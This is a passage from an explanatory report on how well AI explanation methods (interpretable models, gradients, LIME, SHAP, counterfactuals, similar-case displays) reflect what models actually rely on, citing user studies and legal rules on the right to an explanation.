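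Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six had a GAM with its curves. The other five had a model too complex to read, with charts from SHAP, a method that calculates feature scores after the fact. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which is a common way of filling in missing values. The charts showed the resulting spike in predicted income at 38, but only four of the 11 participants found it suspicious. One GAM user noted the spike, couldn't say why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the study covered.

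The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 1.9% could accurately explain what the score axis meant on the charts for single features, and 48% did not understand it at all. GAM users answered more questions about their charts correctly than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. Some participants got doctored charts that showed the least important features as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, especially if they used the GAM, but were about as willing as the others to deploy it.

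*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) later compared having such charts with having none. In the experiment, 119 machine learning practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about a similar model and its data. Those with GAM curves got 44% right and took 3.9 minutes on average. Those with an ordinary programming notebook and no interpretability tools got 59% right and took 19.7 minutes. Two interactive dashboards, meant to encourage more careful thought, did no better than the static charts, and people found the dashboards harder to use.

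The comparison was somewhat unfair to the GAM group, who worked from charts. Each question had a wrong option designed to look right to someone glancing at a chart, and the notebook group used an average of 3.1 of the five available hints, while the GAM group used 1.4. But the GAM group could have asked for more hints. They seem to have stopped once they had an answer that looked good enough, which is how the researchers explain the result.

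People can also read a curve correctly and still be misled if they take it as a fact about the world. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different ways of training GAMs can produce equally accurate models with different or even contradictory patterns. Each set of curves describes its own model exactly, but a data scientist who sees only one set can't know that another would have suggested different conclusions about age and income.

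### The case for using only readable models

None of this weakens the strongest argument for readable models. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that after-the-fact explanations of other models "must be wrong" somewhere. If an explanation matched the original model completely, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. An explanation can also predict the model's output well from the wrong features, like the bank letter that gave a low balance as the reason. For example, an approximation of a crime-risk model might use race when the model itself uses only age and criminal record.

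Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin sets it against a machine-learned list of three rules:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
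3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. A 22-year-old with two prior offences falls under the second rule, and a 30-year-old with the same record falls under none. Anyone can check the result or object that the first rule treats men and women differently. The program that found the list minimised the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it would include a rule only if the rule lowered the error rate by at least one percentage point.

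On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. But COMPAS is secret rather than too complex to understand, and experts designed it without machine learning, so matching it does not prove that three rules can match the best learned model. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which simple and complex learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting rearrest.

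Part of Rudin's case is that a judge who could read COMPAS would see that it ignores how serious the current crime is, and would allow for this. The flat-pricing experiments give some reason to doubt that, since people who could read the pricing formula were worse at allowing for what it missed. The experiments don't count against publishing a model's formula for auditors, defence lawyers and researchers, who can study it at length and would not be using it to decide one case after another. *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) found that professional data scientists trying out an interactive interface had different reasons for interpreting models and tailored their explanations to the audience, weighing simplicity against completeness.

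### What readability costs

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. The team gained far more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again. The census models in the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues fit this pattern, since the GAM was 90.7% accurate and the complex model was 90.4% accurate.

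Models that people can read in full work less well for text and images. A single word or pixel means little on its own, so these data lack the meaningful columns that a table has. Nobody has a rule list or a set of curves that can hold a conversation, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the accuracy gap between additive models and complex ones as "extremely large" for practical vision and language tasks. Rudin argues that designers can build some readable structure into image classifiers without losing accuracy, but the resulting models are still far from readable in full.

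The size of the gap also helps indicate whether after-the-fact scores can be trusted. *InstaSHAP* suggests training a GAM on the same data as the complex model. If the GAM is just as accurate, SHAP's scores for the complex model are generally trustworthy, but if it is much less accurate, they may not be. The scores are therefore safest to trust when a readable model could have been used instead.

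One of Rudin's proposals would forbid unreadable models in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce unreadable models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. Neither would stop anyone from using a language model to draft a letter. But if a bank asked a language model to predict repayment from income, balance and age, a short formula might do just as well, and the weaker rule would require the bank to find out.

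## Do highlights and feature scores show what the model relied on?

When a model is too large to read, designers can still calculate a score for each input after the model produces its output. The interface may show the scores as highlighted words, a bar chart, or a heat map laid over a picture (called a saliency map). Gradients, LIME and Shapley values are three common ways to calculate these scores. They measure different things, so two of them can give different inputs the highest scores even when both are calculated correctly.

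### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. In the bank's toy formula (income in thousands + 2 × balance in thousands + age), the gradient is 1 for income, 2 for balance and 1 for age. In a neural network the gradients vary from case to case, but standard training software calculates them quickly. A network turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, so the method combines the gradients for those numbers into one score per word.

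Plain gradients can miss an input that has already had its full effect. If a model is 99% sure that a film review is positive, making "wonderful" slightly stronger would change almost nothing, so the word gets a score near zero even if it was what convinced the model. One remedy is to multiply each gradient by the input itself. Another, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline such as a black image or an average customer, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the gradient along the way:

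score = (input − baseline) × average gradient between baseline and input

For the refused applicant, who has an income of $50,000, a balance of $4,000 and an age of 32, the results are:

| | Income | Balance | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 50 | 8 | 32 |
| Integrated gradients, from the average approved applicant | −5 | −24 | −3 |

All three rows are true of the same formula, yet balance has the largest score in two of them and the smallest in the other. Gradients also depend on the units. If the bank recorded money in single dollars, the gradient for balance would be 0.002 and age would have the largest score.

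### LIME

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for people who can't see inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described the procedure, which for a text goes as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, deleting random words from each.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
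4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from the words present, using no more than a fixed number of words.

The scores are the formula's multipliers. LIME fits the formula by minimising the sum of weight × (model's output − formula's output)² over all the copies. Each copy's weight is exp(−distance²/σ²), and the designer chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For pictures, LIME makes the copies by greying out patches instead of deleting words.

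Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back from training, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. A check of the training data confirmed the problem. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The developers could then fix the data.

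They also named cases where LIME would fail. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, greying out patches can't show this, since the tint is everywhere. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even among close copies of the input, there may be no linear formula that fits, so they suggested measuring the fit and showing it to the user. Although they called LIME fairly robust to random sampling, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling makes its scores uncertain in ways that users should not overlook.

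### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to features under the name SHAP. A feature's effect can depend on which other features the model already has, so the method adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. If F is the set of all features and v(S) is the output when the model knows only the features in S, the score for feature i is:

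φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a different scoring model gives everyone 50 points, plus 10 for a high income, 20 for a high balance, and another 30 for having both. An applicant with both gets 110. We compare this applicant with one who has neither.

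| Order | Income adds | Balance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 50 = 10 | 110 − 60 = 50 |
| Balance first | 110 − 70 = 40 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 35 |

With two features, both weights in the formula are ½, so it gives the same averages. The scores add up to the 60 points that separate the two applicants, and each score includes half of the 30-point bonus.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive feature scores with three properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features. Adding up to the output is not independent evidence that the scores are faithful to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations use it as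 a test, which methods designed to add up pass trivially.

The result also assumes a definition of "missing", since most models can't run with blanks. Lundberg and Lee average the output over plausible values of the missing features, but practical versions often assume that features are independent and fill in values from other records, so the model may have to score a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Trying every combination of features is also slow, because 20 features have over a million combinations. Kernel SHAP, a widely used shortcut, estimates the Shapley values using LIME's fitting procedure with different weights.

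### Do the scores depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scrambled the learned weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as faithful maps should. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they scrambled.

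With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a photographed bird stayed visible in the maps after several rounds of scrambling, but the pattern of which pixels counted for and against the label was soon unrelated to the original. Both methods multiply by the input, which partly copies the picture into the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out this multiplication for integrated gradients and found that the maps did respond to scrambling.

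Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so they could only memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any classifier. A person judging by eye would probably have accepted the maps.

A method that fails this check is unsuitable for finding faults in a model, but passing is much weaker evidence in a method's favor, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would also pass. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) also cites work by Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld showing that the result depends on the data, so the check alone cannot rank methods.

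### Methods disagree, and so do retrained models

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-one said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. On a small news classifier, they compared the top 11 words from each pair of methods and calculated the share that held the same rank in both lists. For most pairs, that share was under 10%.

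Requiring the same rank is a strict test, and how much the methods disagreed depended on the task. When photographs were divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. When two gradient methods ranked single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. As the bank's formula showed, a disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. But a user who sees one chart headed "most important factors" can't tell that another method would have named others. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, the professionals either used an arbitrary rule to choose between methods, such as picking a favourite, or didn't know what to do.

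Even if the bank uses only one explanation method, its ranking of features can change when the bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are closely correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature without ties. Their example is income and the ratio of debt to income. The two features give a model similar information, so one training run may produce a model that relies more on income and the next a model that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be false of one of them or declare a tie. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

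They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting ties. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know which features tend to matter, but less so to a refused applicant, because only one of those models was used to refuse her. A ranking can be true of that model even if it changes when the model is retrained.

### Hiding a biased model

LIME and Kernel SHAP both explain a model by running it on artificial inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or gender but ignored both on inputs that looked artificial. The resulting explanations made the classifiers look harmless.

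This is a serious problem for a regulator who relies on such explanations to approve a company's model, since the company has an interest in defending it. It is weaker evidence against an honest developer's charts. The trick also did not hide the model's decisions, so comparing approval rates for real men and women would have exposed the bias. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to defend both methods against this kind of attack.

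### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often read a positive score as meaning that more of the feature would raise the output, and a zero as meaning that the feature doesn't matter. Neither follows. Suppose a model awards points for age, rising steadily from 0 at age 20 to 30 at age 40, then falling steadily to 20 at age 60. The comparison group averages 15 points. If the rest of the model only adds things up, the Shapley value for age is the person's points minus 15:

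| Age | Points | Shapley value | Effect of being a year older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 50 | 25 | +10 | −0.5 |

The score compares a person with a group whose ages may be far from theirs, while the effect of being a year older depends on how the points change around that person's age. If the bank changed only the points for people under 25, the group's average would change, and so would the score of every 30-year-old, even though the model would still give people around 30 the same points.

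In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general result. It covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline and which, in a model that only adds features up, score each feature as if it were alone. A user might want to know from the score whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Always answering "raises" is right for 100% of the models where the output rises and 0% of those where it falls, while tossing a coin is right for about half of each. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no way of reading the score can guarantee two percentages that add up to more than 100. The proof requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the case being explained and another way further off, as ordinary neural networks are.

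A guarantee has to hold for every model of that kind, so the scores could still be informative about the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores could be used to infer either the direction of an effect or whether there was a sizeable one. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

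The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour the scores do identify, or to gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes. It also doesn't rule out changing the input and running the model again. For ten features and a model with a known limit on how steeply its output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs could detect an effect of a chosen size over 90% of the time, without false alarms. Answering a single question, such as what the model would do with $2,000 more in the account, takes only one run.

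### Scores for language models

Most of these experiments used older models (image classifiers, small text classifiers and models for tables) that had one output to explain. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece can have its own scores. Scoring every word of a 1,000-word prompt for every word of a 200-word answer gives 200,000 scores, and the designer must decide how to combine them. The impossibility theorem also doesn't carry over directly to highlighted words, because it assumes inputs that can take many values, whereas a word in LIME is either present or absent.

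*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* identifies two other problems with feature scores. Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes to the input, while readers have larger changes in mind, such as removing a word. Deletion methods give the model texts unlike those it trained on.

The choice of test also affects which method looks best. Huang and Chan found that some methods pick out a few words that are enough to reproduce the output, some spread their scores over a wide range of evidence, and some give high scores to nearly everything. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, a version of LIME and a simple search for matching words did well on one measure because the source sentences they selected shared words with the output.

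Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, instead scored features inside a language model, which are patterns in its activity that researchers can link to recognisable ideas. They compared the scores with what happened when they switched features off or strengthened them. They also used pairs of texts that differed only in a known piece of positive or negative wording. When the wording had been added, a relevant feature scored higher than an irrelevant one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had been removed, this happened 52% of the time. Such scores might show that a compliment affected the output, but they would be little use for showing the effect of leaving one out.

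### What a score entitles a user to conclude

A score supports a conclusion only about the comparison that produced it.

| Score | Reasonable conclusion | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of 2 for balance | Near this case, a slightly higher balance adds about 2 points per $1,000 | What a large change would do |
| LIME score of 0.4 for "wonderful" | On copies close to this text, the fitted formula gives a probability 0.4 higher when the word is present | That deleting only this word would lower the model's probability by 0.4 |
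| Shapley value of 25 for income | Income gets 25 of the 60 points between this applicant and the comparison case | What a lower income would cost her |

Suppose the applicant with 110 points sees that her income has a Shapley value of 25 and considers a lower-paid job. She subtracts 25, expects to have 85 points, which is above the 80 the bank requires, and takes the job. But she loses the 10 points for a high income and the whole 30-point bonus, which leaves her with 70, and the bank refuses her. The Shapley value was correct, but it doesn't measure how many points she would lose if her income fell. None of these scores show whether people with higher incomes are really more likely to repay, either. They describe the model, which may have learned a pattern that is false or unfair.

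### What people read into a correct chart

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested how often people conclude more than a display shows in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. Their 200 participants in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw predictions of disease risk from one of two simple models. Each participant saw four displays: a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall, a map of how two features affected one person's result, a counterfactual, and the model itself. All four displays were faithful to the model, so any mistake came from how participants read them.

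For each display, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The display gave enough information to judge only one of them. The bar chart, for example, showed that glucose was the most important factor, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars showed how much each factor mattered and not in which direction.

| | Bar chart | Two-feature map | Counterfactual | Whole model |
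|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about what the display settled | 68% | 85% | 53% | 50% |

Participants did worse on statements that could not be judged from the displays. They did best with the counterfactual, but even then only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer", compared with 33% expected from guessing. They did significantly worse with the bar chart and the map, the two displays they had understood best and rated easiest. The evidence that easier displays mislead more is weaker than this suggests, because neither display's results on these statements differed clearly from those for the whole model.

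When the display gave enough information to judge a statement, participants who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. The reverse was true of the statements about the bar chart and the whole model that couldn't be judged from the display. Some of the errors may come from the format, because people tend to assume that a test question has an answer. "Cannot infer" was right for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than twice on average. A bank customer reading a chart of reasons may make a similar assumption, because nothing on the chart indicates what she can't infer from it.

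### Machine highlights against human ones

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied highlights meant to explain the output of BERT, an early language model that answers a question by picking out words from a passage. They first asked 40 people to answer such questions and explain their answers, some by highlighting the passage and some in writing. The human and machine highlights overlapped by only about 21%. This alone doesn't show that the machine highlights are wrong, because they are supposed to show what BERT used, not what a person would use.

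Another 136 people then judged whether answers were right. Each saw one kind of explanation or none. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine's, even though the people who made them had been explaining their own answers. Marking where the answer appeared in the passage got similar ratings to the human highlights.

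Integrated gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw them judged the most answers correctly. People shown no explanation did better than those shown the human highlights. These differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance, and some groups had only about 15 people. Across all participants, however, those who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations did better. Half the answers were wrong, so distrust was bound to help, and the same pattern might not appear with a model that is usually right.

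One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The title in the passage is Khagan, but BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The machine highlights included "posthumously declared", which comes just before BERT's answer in the passage. These highlights may well show what BERT relied on, but they also make the wrong answer look right to a hurried reader.

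## What do similar cases and "what would have changed the result" tell a user?

A bank can run its model on altered versions of an application until the result changes, then tell the applicant which alteration changed it. It can also show her what happened to a similar customer. Both are alternatives to scoring every input, and both are easy to read. But the bank has to choose what to show from many possible alterations and customers, and its choice can mislead her even if everything she reads is true.

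### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual search looks for an input that gets the desired output and is as close as possible to the real one. Wachter and colleagues do this by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered application and y′ is the score it needs. The squared term is a penalty for missing the needed score, and d is a penalty for changing the application. The search gradually raises λ, which makes a miss more costly, until the altered application scores close enough to the target.

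To calculate d, they divide the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, then add up the results. A change of $5,000 therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot between customers. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median.

Take the refused applicant from the toy loan model and keep her age at 32, which leaves two features. Her income in thousands plus twice her balance in thousands comes to 58, and she needs 78. Suppose the typical spread is $10,000 for income and $8,000 for balance. She could earn $20,000 more, at a distance of 20/10 = 2, or have $10,000 more in her account, at a distance of 10/8 = 1.25. The search therefore changes her balance:

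| λ | Best change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | None | 58 |
| 0.01 | $8,438 more in the account | 74.9 |
| 1 | $9,984 more in the account | 77.97 |

The bank would round the last figure up to $10,000. But the answer depends on how the designer measures distance:

| Measure of distance | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Spread of $10,000 for income and $8,000 for balance | $10,000 more in the account |
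| Spread of $10,000 for income and $4,000 for balance | $20,000 more income |
| Squared changes in dollars, ignoring spread | $4,000 more income and $8,000 more in the account |

All three answers are true of the same model. The bank could get the second answer instead of the first just by measuring the spread among a different group of customers.

### True, but misleading or useless

Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on a dataset that tends to produce models biased against black students. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The researchers then searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. For one black student, the changes were a higher exam score and being white. For a white student with a low prediction, the only change was a higher exam score, although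 the same network had made both predictions. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is therefore evidence that the prediction depended on race, but users can't infer that race was irrelevant when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

A bank could take advantage of this. If its model also deducted points for the applicant's postcode, the bank could truthfully tell her that $14,000 in her account would have been enough, and not mention that a different postcode would also have been enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which the search can find by starting from different random points. This helps only if the bank includes the embarrassing ones. Wachter and colleagues expect statistics on many decisions to work better than explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias.

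The search can also return impossible values. When Wachter and colleagues measured distance by squared changes, without adjusting for each feature's spread, the search returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Designers can prevent this by limiting each feature to realistic values, but a realistic value may still be out of the person's control. Counterfactuals for a model of diabetes risk included a different insulin level two hours after a test, which a patient can't simply choose.

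The method also treats features as independent, so it may raise someone's income without changing anything that usually goes with a higher income. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly because causal models are hard to build, and partly because people can use counterfactuals to find errors in their records, and they think it is sensible to treat such errors as independent. If an applicant has $15,000 and reads that $14,000 would have been enough, they learn that the bank's data are wrong. Using a counterfactual this way seems safer than treating it as financial advice.

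Even good advice can become outdated, because banks retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues describe the advice as based on the "current decision-making model". Suppose the applicant takes two years to save the $10,000, and by then the bank's new model awards only 1.5 points per $1,000 in the account. She now scores 50 + 21 + 34 = 105, and the bank refuses her again. The explanation was true when she read it, but the bank had not committed to keeping the same model.

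Despite these problems, refused applicants may be more receptive to counterfactuals than many other users. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of advertising and loans in which people generally preferred lists of important factors, but disliked counterfactuals less after a negative decision. The studies measured only people's preferences, so they don't show which explanations helped them.

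### Ranges instead of single values

A single counterfactual doesn't show whether a larger change would also work, so some methods search for a region of inputs that would change the result and give a range for each feature. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested such ranges on 236 online participants who estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. The researchers compared four conditions: no explanation, SHAP feature scores, a single counterfactual, and a counterfactual with ranges. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes that would lower the AI's price by €50,000.

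For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's price and the explanation before they estimated the true price. Only those shown ranges did significantly better than those given no explanation. For the next 20, participants estimated both the true price and the AI's price before seeing the answers, and no group did significantly better than another. Röber and colleagues describe the first result as better understanding of the model, but the second suggests that participants had not learned to predict its prices.

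For the last 30 houses, participants chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than those with no explanation, but the other two groups did not. This difference appeared only when all ten features of the house were visible. When the researchers hid three of them, every group chose the AI more than half the time, and none of the explanations made a significant difference.

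Röber and colleagues call ranges clearly superior, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, and single counterfactuals came close to significantly improving the first set of estimates (p = 0.079). The extra reliance probably helped in this task, because participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But all participants used the same AI, so the experiment can't show whether ranges would also make people rely more on a bad one.

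### Similar by whose measure?

Somebody still has to define "similar" before a user can be shown a similar past case, even though the case really happened. Suppose one past customer matches the applicant except for having $6,000 more in the account, and another matches her except for earning $7,000 more. The customer with the larger balance is closer to her in dollars. But the bank's model gives that customer 12 more points than her and the higher earner only 7 more, so the higher earner is closer in points. If the two customers had different outcomes, the choice of measure would determine whether the case shown supported the refusal.

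The model may also not have used the case directly. Some simple models decide by looking up the most similar records, and for these, showing the same records is faithful. Most models instead use their training data to adjust a formula or a network, so removing one customer from the data might not change the applicant's result, however much that customer resembles her.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, try to bring such examples closer to the model. They borrow from property valuers, who take the sale price of a similar house and correct it for each difference. Their method draws a path from the example to the house in question and fits it to the model's predictions along the way. It also favours paths with few, even steps that change each feature only once, which makes the path easier to read but less faithful. In one example from their interface, the path starts from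 a real house that sold for $600,000:

| Change to the example | Correction | Corrected price |
|---|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second example, corrected in the same way, came to $662,300. The interface averaged the two, giving more weight to the more similar house, and estimated $620,200.

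The steps let a user notice something odd, since moving the house about 80 metres closer to downtown adds $44,800, but not tell whether the model or the path is at fault. The model's predictions for the first example and the house in question differ by $49,800, while the corrections add up to only about $29,000, so the path doesn't account for the whole difference. The choice of examples still depends on the designer. In their tests without users, Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by putting all features on a common scale and adding up the differences, regardless of how much each feature mattered to the model.

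They then asked 330 people to estimate house prices or salaries, giving a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. People who saw step-by-step corrections made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than people who saw uncorrected examples, a formula fitted to the examples, or simpler corrections made all at once. But the groups did not differ significantly in how helpful and easy to use they rated the displays. Errors fell when people saw two examples instead of one, but rose again when they saw four instead of three.

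These results don't show that reading the steps helped. The method's estimates were also the most accurate in the tests without users, so participants may have done better just by copying them. In an earlier study with 25 people, one participant said that after a few practice cases he was convinced by the corrected prices and felt lazy about opening the table of steps.

Five property professionals liked the one-change-at-a-time corrections, which resembled their own work. One saw the invented houses along the path as useful extra reference points when real ones were scarce. Another objected that these houses have no market price, so basing further corrections on them could add uncertainty. This kind of display starts with a real sale, and users need to see where the invented houses begin.

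### Showing the training data as a whole

A designer can also describe the data the model learned from, instead of picking out single cases. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, built a question-and-answer display covering how a dataset was collected, who was in it, what it was suitable for and what was wrong with it. They showed 27 people versions of the display for four imaginary systems. The data for bail decisions and facial expression recognition had obvious faults, such as small samples and an imbalance of gender and race. The data for university admissions and speaker recognition were fairly balanced.

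On a trust scale from 6 to 42, the median was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with faulty data. Participants also rated the systems with balanced data as fairer. In interviews, 22 of the 27 said their trust depended on what the display contained, while the other five said the mere existence of the display made them trust the systems more. Some participants thought they would have trusted a system more without the display, because they would not have known about the system's faults.

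Most people reacted to the content, which is encouraging. But each system always came with the same quality of data, so people may have trusted the bail system less partly because they dislike the idea of automated bail decisions. The study also had no group without the display, and it measured what people said about trust, not whether they relied on the systems.

A description of the data is also a poor explanation of any one decision. An applicant who learns that only 1% of past applicants came from her country has reason to worry about how well the model works for people like her, but she still doesn't know whether her nationality affected her result. Even a balanced dataset wouldn't guarantee that it had no effect.

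### Must a legal reason be true?

Organisations often show these displays because the law requires them to give reasons. In the US, Regulation B covers the "adverse action notices" in which lenders give their reasons for refusing credit. Under its official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". A letter that gave the applicant's balance as the reason would break the rule, however convincing it was, if the model used only income. The rule is less strict about whether applicants can understand the reasons, since the lender need not explain the factors it names.

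A lender also can't safely copy its reasons from a counterfactual. If we take $4,000 as the typical spread of balances, the closest counterfactual for our applicant changes only her income. But compared with the average approved applicant, she lost 24 points on her balance and 5 on her income, so a notice that mentioned only income would leave out what looks like the main reason.

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation, and proposed counterfactuals partly as a way round this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the case of the customer refused a phone contract worth €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions with significant effects.

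The parties also disputed whether the explanation was true. Dun & Bradstreet, the credit assessment company, had told the customer that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received indicated that she had very good credit, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. That court asked whether she must be able to check such information for herself. Its expert thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges that earned each value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check what she was given.

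The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied", and must also be concise and intelligible. A reassuring but false account fails this test, and so does a formula that the customer can't follow. She may not be able to check the account herself, because if the company objects that the information contains trade secrets, the Court requires it to give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

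The Court accepted that counterfactuals could be appropriate, but a counterfactual on its own seems unlikely to be enough, because the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. If she is told only that she would have got the contract with a higher income, she can't know whether her address also affected the decision.

The EU's newer AI law, the *EU AI Act*, creates a separate right in Article 86. When an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that this applies even if a human made the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only fully automated ones. Article 86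 doesn't contain the words "actually applied", but an organisation that misdescribed the system's role would hardly have explained it. The article also doesn't expressly require an account of how the model itself reached its output.

It is unclear whether a refused borrower can use this right yet. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, although the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, an amendment passed that summer postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify such systems as high-risk. Article 86 was not postponed, so it formally applies already, even though it depends on a classification that is not yet in effect.

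## Does a stated confidence match how often the system is right?

A confidence display gives an estimate of how likely an output is to be right, whereas feature scores, similar cases and counterfactuals describe what the output depends on. The estimate may be shown as a percentage or a phrase such as "probably", and the figure for a single answer can vary a lot depending on how the designer obtains it.

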